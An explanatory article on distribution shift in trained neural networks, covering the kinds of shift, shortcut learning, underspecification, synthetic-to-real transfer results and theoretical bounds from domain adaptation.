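# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution generalisation in trained neural networks: what synthetic-to-real transfer results show

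## What are distribution shift and synthetic-to-real transfer?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution those examples came from and the distribution of the data on which the network is later used or tested. Synthetic data is training data produced by a program, a simulator or a generative model rather than recorded from the world. Synthetic-to-real transfer is a network's performance on real data or tasks after training on synthetic data. It nearly always involves some distribution shift because the network is trained on artificial data and tested on real data.

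The standard theory of machine learning rules out distribution shift by assuming that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), as *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes. Let Q be the training distribution, P the target distribution, x an input such as an image, and y its label. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the network f is on one example. Training reduces the average loss over a sample from Q, and with enough examples that average is close to the expected loss under Q. Users care about the expected loss under P, which is the same if P and Q are the same distribution. When they differ, training doesn't ensure that a network with a low loss under Q also has a low loss under P. A held-out test set from the original collection can't reveal the problem, because it also estimates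 the loss under Q.

The grocery-delivery company Instacart encountered distribution shift in March 2020. One of its models predicts whether a store will have a product in stock. It had been trained on several weeks of records in which delivery workers marked items as found or not found. When the pandemic began, customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes and eggs, so conditions in stores no longer matched those records. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that the company's accuracy metric for item availability fell from 93% to 61%. Engineers cut the training window to at most ten days of recent data, scored products every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By June the metric was about 85%.

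### How the joint distribution changes

The joint distribution Q(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of an input and a label. It splits into factors in two ways:

Q(x, y) = Q(x) · Q(y | x) = Q(y) · Q(x | y)

Q(x) is how common each input is, and Q(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input. Q(y) is how common each label is, and Q(x | y) is how likely each input is for a given label. Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors differs between Q and P. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, lists them in this form. The examples below come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

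| Shift | Factor that changes | Factor that stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | Training on photographs of cats and dogs, testing on cartoons of them |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | A disease becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink |

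Concept shift (or concept drift) is perhaps the hardest of these to adapt to, because a classifier is trained to estimate Q(y | x). Instacart's trouble looks largely like concept shift, because the same product in the same store had a different chance of being available. Usage of these terms varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for any change in the labels that go with an input, whether or not the inputs change as well. It also includes new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

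Label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well as P(y). Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, and half the people in the training data are sick. A patient with the symptom then has a 90% chance of being sick, and a well-trained model will output that figure. If the model is then used in a population where 1% are sick, the correct figure is about 8% by Bayes' rule, even though the symptom's rates among sick people and among healthy people haven't changed.

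The categories can also overlap. If the input fully determines the label, changing the mix of labels changes how common different inputs are but leaves P(y | x) the same, so the shift meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that this overlap disappears only under a stricter definition of covariate shift that also requires P(x | y) to change.

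Real shifts usually involve more than one kind of change. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. P(y) therefore differed between systems, and so did the images. A separate network could identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone more than 99.9% of the time for Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. A pneumonia model trained on data from those two systems together reached an AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) of 0.931 on new patients from the same systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.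 Part of this gap came from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not after the shift. Performance was significantly worse on outside hospital systems in three of the study's five comparisons and statistically indistinguishable in the other two, so a shift in the data does not always cause a measurable loss of performance.

After critics found the pure types of shift insufficient for common tasks, theorists proposed assumptions that allow mixtures. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a class of shifts that arise when a label shift follows a covariate shift, or the reverse. Some assumption is still unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog". Without target labels, no algorithm could distinguish this from no change at all.

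### Inside and outside the support

The size of a shift matters less than one might expect, and whether it stays inside the support of Q matters more. The support is the region of inputs to which Q gives probability. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) illustrates the difference with photographs of cats and dogs. If 90% of the cats in the training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a test set with the proportions reversed is out-of-distribution (OOD). It is still inside the support, because the training set includes some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. If the training photographs are all taken in daytime and the test photographs at night, the test set is outside the support, because the training set contains no night scenes.

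When the target distribution lies within the support of the training distribution, *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) calls the shift "reweighted", because the target spreads its probability differently over the same region. The experimenter can in principle compensate by weighting each training example by the density ratio P(x)/Q(x). Reweighting cannot help outside the support, where there are no training examples and the network must extrapolate. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) observes that the problem is then ill-posed unless one assumes some relation between source and target, because the correct label for an input outside the support could be anything.

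With natural data, the boundary between shifts inside and outside the training data's support is blurry. A shift from photographs to sketches is partly both, because some sketches look nearly photographic and most do not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, then used its output to estimate how likely each sketch was to have come from the photograph dataset. This is a workable approximation, but the true support is still unknown.

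### What the developer knows about the target

Methods for handling distribution shift differ in how much target data they use. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) describes the options for oil and gas drilling, where each well has its own data distribution and a model must predict drill vibration in a new well. If engineers already have unlabelled measurements from the new well, the problem is unsupervised domain adaptation. If they also have a few labelled measurements, it is semi-supervised domain adaptation. If they have no data from the well until the model is in use, it is domain generalisation.

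Wang and colleagues formally define domain generalisation as using data from one or more source domains, each with its own joint distribution, to find the function with the lowest expected loss on a test domain. The test domain's distribution differs from those of all the sources, and its data are not used in training. In one standard dataset, the sources are sketches, cartoons and paintings, and the target is photographs. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, a survey of models that assign a class to every pixel, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) use a stricter definition, under which the developer has no access to the target domain and no knowledge of it. This standard is hard to meet in synthetic-to-real work. Someone who adjusts a simulator until a model does well on a set of real photographs has used the target, even if the training data contained no photographs.

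A change of task differs from a change of domain. When a detector is trained on rendered cars and tested on photographed ones, the task stays the same, with the same labels and roughly the same rule for assigning them. A language model trained on generated logic puzzles and tested on mathematics faces a new task, with different kinds of question and a different set of possible answers. Covariate, label and concept shift are not meant for this second case, because they compare two distributions over the same inputs and labels. Success on a new task requires some skill to carry over, and evidence of transfer between domains does not establish that it does.

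### How synthetic data is made

Simulators and renderers work from an explicit model of a scene. A renderer computes an image from a description of shapes, materials and lights, and a physics simulator computes how bodies move and collide. The labels are exact because the program placed every car and kerb and can output the class of each pixel. However, the appearance and physics may be wrong, and the data covers only what the designers thought to include. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture. The mechanism is clear, but the chapter doesn't name the company or give any figures, so the story is more an illustration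 than evidence.

Generative models learn from real data and produce new samples. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, do this for images, and large language models do it for text. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, describe the procedure as estimating the real distribution and then sampling from the estimate, which becomes Q. They favour it for high-dimensional data, where hand-written equations and simulations are typically oversimplified. The samples are more realistic, but their labels are less exact. For example, a picture made from the prompt "a heron" may show a stork. The estimate can also be misspecified, meaning that the model gets features of the real distribution systematically wrong, and drawing more samples then repeats the error instead of averaging it out. When developers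 train successive models only on the output of earlier ones, the later models lose diversity and misrepresent the tails of the original data, so rare cases are affected most. This failure is known as model collapse.

Developers do not always want Q to match P. Abdel-Azim and colleagues give the example of a researcher who takes a clinical dataset with few adverse events and adds generated patients who had one. The researcher introduces this label shift on purpose, hoping that the trained model will improve enough to justify the distortion.

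Procedural generators create tasks by rule, and a program called a verifier checks whether each answer or final state is correct. For example, a Sudoku generator can fill a valid grid and blank out some cells, and its verifier checks the rows, columns and boxes. Such data hardly needs to look realistic, and the marking is exact with respect to the rule being checked. Coverage and difficulty are less certain, because ten million generated puzzles may all be solvable with one trick, or be much easier than the problems people want solved. Simulated software extends this approach to tasks with many steps. An environment sets a task, responds to each of the model's actions and scores the outcome. The verifier needs scrutiny here, because a check on the final state can pass work that a human reviewer would reject.

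### Pretraining, fine-tuning and RLVR

Synthetic data can be used at several stages of training. Pretraining is a long first stage on a large and varied dataset, such as millions of labelled photographs or a large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For instance, Zech and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on X-rays.

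Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about how pretraining and fine-tuning each affect a model's behaviour. Take logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and suppose that all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a limited subspace of the possible inputs. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, then determines the part of the weights that acts within the subspace and leaves the rest at its pretrained value. The model's behaviour on inputs in the subspace therefore depends only on the fine-tuning data, while its behaviour on other inputs also depends on pretraining. Deep networks are not linear, so the theorem can guide intuition about them but doesn't guarantee that they behave this way.

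Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. The model produces several answers to each task, a verifier scores them, and a weight update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions. The experimenter chooses the tasks, but the model generates the answers, so part of the training distribution changes as the model does.

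### Why experimenters train on synthetic data

Nobody can list everything in a dataset collected from the web, so nobody can be sure that a given test lies outside it. With synthetic data, the experimenter controls Q, and knows it exactly when a hand-written program generates the data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on linear functions with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Accuracy was good on the training interval and dropped sharply outside it. If the test had used inputs between 1 and 2, the larger numbers could have explained the drop. Inputs between −1 and 0 are the same size as the training inputs, so the change of support was enough to cause it.

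Experimenters who control the data can also change one thing at a time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet pictures so that the colour matched the label in training but not in the test, and in a separate experiment they turned the test pictures upside down. A developer who suspects that a renderer's textures are the problem can change only the textures and measure again on real images.

Even when Q is known for the synthetic stage, the network may also have learned from other data. Many models in recent experiments were first pretrained on web data, so real tasks are "out-of-distribution" only relative to the synthetic set. A good score on those tasks may be due in large part to the pretraining. Comparing the same pretrained model with and without synthetic training isolates the effect of the synthetic data.

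## Why do trained models fail on data unlike their training data?

Many functions can reach the same low loss on examples drawn from the training distribution Q but give different answers on other inputs. A network can therefore fail under shift because its training data did not determine the right answer for the new inputs, or because the data favoured a wrong one.

### What the training data leaves open

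Data can be too limited to determine a model's unknown values, as in the early weeks of an epidemic. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an outbreak using a standard model with unknown values for the transmission rate, β, and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference.

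Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. An illness with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 1.2 and D = 1 both fit the early counts. At the peak, about 30% of the population would have the ten-day illness at once, but only about 1.5% would have the one-day illness. D'Amour and colleagues fitted their model by gradient descent and found that its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

Neural networks have the same difficulty, and they have far more adjustable numbers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to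 use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes.

The network's inductive bias determined which rule it learned. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions built into a model, including those in its architecture. This network was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, so it could easily represent a rule about position. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the shortcut, even with the same training pictures.

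### When the shortcut is the best answer

The star and moon pictures fitted the shape rule and the position rule equally well. In other datasets the shortcut fits better. Suppose a label has two equally common values and a network sees two features. A core feature, which will stay reliable after the shift, matches the label 90% of the time. A shortcut matches it 98% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent. Bayes' rule turns each into an amount of evidence, measured in log-odds:

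core feature: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

shortcut: ln(0.98 / 0.02) = ln 49 ≈ 3.9

The log-odds from independent features add, so when the two features disagree, the total favours the shortcut's label by about 1.7, a probability of 84%. The most accurate possible classifier under Q therefore always predicts the label the shortcut indicates, and it scores 98%. A classifier that used only the core feature would score 90%, and a developer comparing the two on held-out data from Q would discard the core-feature classifier.

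Now suppose the shortcut becomes uninformative and matches the label only half the time. The classifier still follows it and is right 50% of the time, while the core feature alone would give 90% accuracy. The classifier is also overconfident. The two features now disagree in half the cases, and in those cases it assigns its answer a probability of 84% but is right only 10% of the time.

More training examples would not help, because they would only give more precise estimates of the same 90% and 98%. Accuracy after the shift would rise to 90% if the network could also read a second core feature, as reliable as the first and independent of the other features given the label. The two core features would have a combined log-odds weight of 4.4, enough to outweigh the shortcut whenever the two agreed.

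D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the model that is best for the training data is wrong for its intended use. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, and they may have based those judgments on information missing from the photographs, so the best classifier for those photographs had to use the ink. Patients who have not yet been examined by a doctor have no such markings.

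Models can also learn shortcuts from ordinary patterns in the world. Most photographs of cows show grass, so detecting grass is a good way to detect cows in a typical dataset. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that misclassified a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

### Texture, shape and local detail

Image classifiers can take a shortcut by identifying objects from their texture rather than their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested for this with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a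 standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

ImageNet may explain this preference. A modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, so the task often doesn't require an object's overall shape. The experimenters then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained another ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. This network classified by shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from the data. The network trained on repainted pictures also reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary ones, while the network trained on ordinary pictures reached 16.4% on repainted ones.

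Later experiments have weakened the claim that texture was the main shortcut. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when the researchers cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. Part of the drop may come from the seams between shuffled pieces, which no training photograph has.

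Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the conflict pictures were hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from the full set of ImageNet labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The usual score also doesn't show how much a network recognises, because it is a ratio. Accuracies of 8% on shape and 2% on texture give the same score as 80% and 20%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture only from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores as much as training on repainted pictures did. These results are better evidence that networks depend on small local details than that they depend on texture specifically.

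Training on both pictures and text seems to reduce the problem. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained this way came closest to the human pattern. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision encoders mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict pictures, while language-guided ones shifted markedly towards shape. This second result relies on the kind of test that Kim and colleagues criticise.

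### Sentence patterns as shortcuts in language models

Language models can learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created this association on purpose by fine-tuning OLMo 2, a family of openly released language models, on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as a place and its country. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, a set order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

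The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 94% of the statements correctly when a fact appeared in its usual pattern. This fell to 40% when the same kind of fact appeared in a pattern from another subject area. When key words were replaced with their antonyms but the usual pattern stayed, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. It did so only 13% of the time when the pattern was filled with random words of the right parts of speech, so the pattern alone was not sufficient. Shaib and colleagues' controlled experiment suggests that extreme cases like their opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", are uncommon.

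They also tested models they had not trained. On a sentiment classification task, GPT-4o scored 69% with synonyms substituted into its "in-domain" patterns and 36% with synonyms in the others. This evidence is weaker because the experimenters could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the dataset. They also counted a pattern as in-domain for an example if the model had already answered correctly with it, which builds part of the gap into the comparison. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no gap on a second task, scoring 84% and 81%. The study did not include reasoning models, so it is unclear whether writing out intermediate steps would remove the effect.

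### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues looked for repeated training runs that failed in different ways, which would not happen if the training data forced every good model to use the same shortcut. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores under Q. These models may behave differently under P, and the developer cannot use their scores under Q to choose among them.

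"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines chance choices such as the starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

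Medical and language models showed similar differences. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The experimenters also trained 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, all based on the language model BERT. On the standard test, the versions' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The experimenters also measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women or men, and compared this with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

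Most of the loss under shift comes from something the copies share rather than from these differences. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, and the spread between copies was small by comparison. However, changing the seed explores only a small part of the possible solutions, so a much more robust network might exist that none of the 50 runs found.

### A test with measurable distance

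For most models, nobody can measure how far a test example lies from the training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) made this possible by defining a tiny programming language in which every program is a formula in one variable x. A formula can use at most six operations, chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. Enumerating the valid formulas produced about 7 million distinct programs.

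A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that turned each input into its output. A program counted as correct if it matched all 1,000 outputs, even if it looked different from the original. The main score, pass@1, is the success rate with one attempt per problem.

The researchers measured how much programs differ in behaviour (semantic distance) and in structure (syntactic distance). For semantic distance, they ran each program on a fixed grid of inputs, standardised the outputs and compressed them into 32 numbers. For syntactic distance, they broke each program's structure into small subtrees and compressed the subtree counts into another 32 numbers. Each distance is the ordinary geometric distance between two programs' lists of numbers. For example, the programs x and x + x − x behave identically but have different structures. Replacing the exponential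 in exp(x × x) with a sine changes only one operation but produces very different behaviour.

One experiment tested density generalisation, which is performance under a shift that stays inside the support. The "syntactic" set spread its samples evenly over program structures, and the "semantic" set spread them evenly over behaviours. For the "diverse" set, the researchers sampled evenly across groups of programs with identical behaviour, keeping structurally different versions within each group. Each training set had a million programs, and each test set had a thousand. The pass@1 results were:

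| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Voigt and colleagues report that diverse sampling raised out-of-distribution pass@1 to about 19%, from about 10% for the semantically trained model. The gain over the syntactically trained model was smaller, since that model already scored 13% to 16% outside its own distribution. The semantically trained model did much better than the diversely trained one on semantic tests. Breadth of coverage alone is unlikely to explain the benefit of diverse sampling, because the diverse set clusters near the dense centre of both spaces, while the other two training sets reach further into the sparse outer regions.

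Another experiment tested support generalisation, which is performance outside the region the training data covers. The researchers drew a boundary around the central 80% of programs, trained the transformer on programs inside it and tested on both sides. With the boundary in semantic space, pass@1 was 13.1% both inside and outside. With the boundary in syntactic space, pass@1 fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative loss of about 30%. The transformer could therefore produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar structures but had more trouble with unfamiliar structures.

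Larger models scored higher on every measure but did not close the syntactic gap. With ten attempts per problem, success rates still differed, at 41.6% inside the boundary and 30.5% outside it. Under shift, the problems the models solved tended to lie closer to a training program than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly interpolate between programs they have seen. However, their largest transformer had only eight layers, and none of the models wrote out intermediate reasoning.

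The researchers also repeated the study with only one program for each behaviour. The best pass@1 fell from 30.5% to 2.4%, which they attribute to the loss of alternative ways to write each function. The new training set was also ten times smaller, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The relative loss outside the syntactic boundary grew to 56%, but in absolute terms this was a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%.

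### Does large-scale pretraining leave anything out of distribution?

A common objection is that these failures matter less for models pretrained on much of the internet, because few tasks are out of distribution for them. Voigt and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why large models often score above 90% on coding benchmarks. They argue that as the training set grows, almost any benchmark problem will closely resemble one in it, so the model can adapt a solution it has seen. This fits their finding that solved problems lie closer to the training data than unsolved ones. However, they did not measure the distance between any large model's training data and a benchmark, so the explanation is still a conjecture for large models.

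Scale greatly reduces some failures. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger image network, pretrained on 300 million pictures before fine-tuning on ImageNet. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, it scored 52.0%, compared with 25.9% for ResNet-50. Because the network was also larger, the extra pictures may not account for all of the improvement.

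Underspecification persisted in the larger network. Among copies that shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast. Shortcuts can also persist, because a larger collection of photographs may have the same proportion of cows on grass as a smaller one. Even though it will contain more cows on beaches, a classifier trained for average accuracy still gains from using the grass.

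Fine-tuning can also teach a shortcut to a broadly pretrained model. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models that had already trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About twenty thousand statements were enough to make the models tie facts to sentence patterns. Fine-tuning a broadly pretrained model on narrow synthetic data carries the same risk.

More training data can make performance under shift worse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) simulated a linear classifier trained on data with some wrong labels and many irrelevant features. Larger training sets raised its accuracy under Q and lowered it under the shifted distribution. A larger set contains more wrong labels, and a classifier that fits them all exactly has to put weight on more of the irrelevant features, so its predictions change when those features shift. In related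 experiments on satellite images, higher accuracy under Q no longer came with lower accuracy under shift when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the network had fitted every wrong label.

The objection is also hard to test when a developer keeps the training data secret. If a critic counts every success as in-distribution and every failure as out-of-distribution, no result could contradict the objection. Testing it requires choosing a measure of distance from the training data before seeing the scores, as Voigt and colleagues did for their small language.

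## When is training on synthetic data guaranteed to work on real data?

A guarantee needs an assumption that connects the synthetic distribution Q to the real distribution P. The simplest one is coverage, which means that P lies inside the support of Q. Suppose also that both distributions share the same labelling rule, so that P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Let e(x) be the probability that a classifier mislabels input x. Its error under P is then

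error under P = ∫ e(x) P(x) dx = ∫ e(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · Q(x) dx ≤ C · (error under Q)

where C is the largest value of the density ratio P(x)/Q(x). The second step multiplies and divides by Q(x), which is possible only where Q(x) is above zero.

For example, suppose rainy scenes make up 1% of a set of rendered street pictures and 10% of real ones. The density ratio is 10 for rainy scenes and about 0.91 for the rest, so C is 10. A detector that fails on every rainy scene and succeeds on all others has an error of 1% on the rendered pictures and 10% on the real ones, which is the most the bound allows. The bound is useful only if C times the synthetic error is well below 100%. With a synthetic error of 5% and a C of 20, it allows a real error of 100%.

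### Importance weighting

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each synthetic example by the density ratio, which makes the expected weighted loss under Q equal to the expected loss under P. In the street example, each rainy picture gets a weight of 10 and every other picture gets a weight of 0.91.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. A common approximation for the effective number of examples is the actual number divided by the average squared weight. With 10,000 rendered pictures and 1% rain, this gives about 5,500. If only 0.01% of the pictures showed rain, each rainy one would have a weight of 1,000 and the effective number would fall to about 100. The set would contain about one rainy picture, which would represent a tenth of all real scenes. If the renderer never produced rain, no choice of weights could help. The developer must also estimate the ratio of the two densities,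 which is difficult for pictures because neither is known. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Abdel-Azim and colleagues list among the methods for moving to a new domain, uses the same weights to estimate error and has the same limits.

Weighting matters most when a model is too simple to be right everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with inputs between 0 and 1. The classifier labels everything below a threshold 1 and everything above it 0, and training sets only the threshold. Synthetic inputs are spread evenly over this range, and real inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The correct label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which mislabels 10% of synthetic inputs and every real one. Weighted training ignores inputs below 0.9, moves the threshold to 1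 and makes no errors on real data.

Now suppose the correct label for real inputs is 0. Ordinary training then labels them all correctly, while weighted training labels them all incorrectly. The developer sees the same labelled synthetic data and unlabelled real inputs in both cases, so they can't tell from the data whether to use the weights.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that requires neither coverage nor a shared labelling rule. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could return. For every classifier h in H,

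error under P ≤ error under Q + ½ d(Q, P) + λ

The middle term, ½ d(Q, P), measures the difference between the two domains using pairs of classifiers in H. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of inputs under Q and some fraction under P, and the term is the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors under Q and P that a single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, so a low error on synthetic data is little reason to expect a low error on real data.

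The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. Under P, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½ d(Q, P) higher under P than under Q. Under Q, they disagree at a rate no greater than the sum of their error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

Developers can estimate the difference between domains without labelling any real data. They train a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from real ones and add its error rates on the two groups. Subtracting that sum from one gives half of a simpler divergence, which is no larger than d(Q, P) if H includes a classifier that gives every input the same label. If the domain classifier can only guess, it is wrong 50% of the time on each group, so the estimate is zero. If it is wrong 1% of the time on each group, the estimate is 0.98, and the bound on real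 error is then at least 98%.

Flexible networks make this problem worse, because a larger H contains more pairs of classifiers that could reveal a difference between the domains. The finite-sample bound also includes a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled inputs from each domain, the penalty is more than 21, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Estimating λ requires labelled real data, which the developer may not have.

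Such a bound is called vacuous because it permits any error rate. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested published bounds on image classification tasks and found them all vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the terms that account for finite samples, especially where these interacted with the measure of domain shift. Combining the bounds with data-dependent PAC-Bayes analysis, a newer technique, tightened them greatly.

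### What no algorithm can guarantee

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for these assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which the synthetic inputs are odd multiples of a small number, such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, all labelled 0, and the real inputs are the even multiples, all labelled 1. No input occurs in both sets, so the shared labelling rule holds trivially. The two sets also look almost identical to threshold classifiers, because any interval contains nearly the same share of each. But a classifier that is perfect on the synthetic inputs can be wrong on essentially every real one. In the Ben-David bound, this failure is reflected in a large λ, which is close to 1 here.

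The theorems apply to any algorithm that receives labelled synthetic data and unlabelled real data. The proof constructs two possible labelling rules that agree with all the synthetic labels but give opposite labels to every real input. The algorithm receives the same data whichever rule is true, and any classifier's errors on real inputs under the two rules add up to 100%. Therefore, for at least one of the rules, the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of returning a classifier with an error of 50% or more.

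Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that a shared labelling rule is not enough, even with either a small d(Q, P) or a small λ. A small d(Q, P) and a small λ together are enough, whether or not the labelling rule is shared.

The synthetic and real inputs in these examples never coincide, but the same failures occur if Q gives each real input a tiny probability. Coverage then holds, but the density ratio is so large that a training set of realistic size will probably contain none of those inputs. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* reaches a similar conclusion for covariate shift, where guarantees require either strong prior knowledge of the task or prohibitively large training samples.

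### Learning rates when synthetic data covers real data

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) analyse networks trained only on synthetic data for tasks with two labels. They assume that synthetic and real data share a labelling rule. Their results concern excess error, which is how much a network's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Even that classifier makes some errors if the input does not fully determine the label.

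Their Theorem 3 applies when Q covers P and the density ratio is bounded. In that case, the guarantee for real data improves with more synthetic examples at the same rate as the usual guarantee for matched training and test data, apart from a constant factor. In symbols, with high probability,

excess error under P ≲ √(a + rₙ)

where n is the number of synthetic examples and ≲ hides the constant. The term rₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term a is an approximation floor, which remains if no network in the chosen class can match the true label probabilities under Q. When a is zero, halving the guaranteed excess error takes 16 times as many examples.

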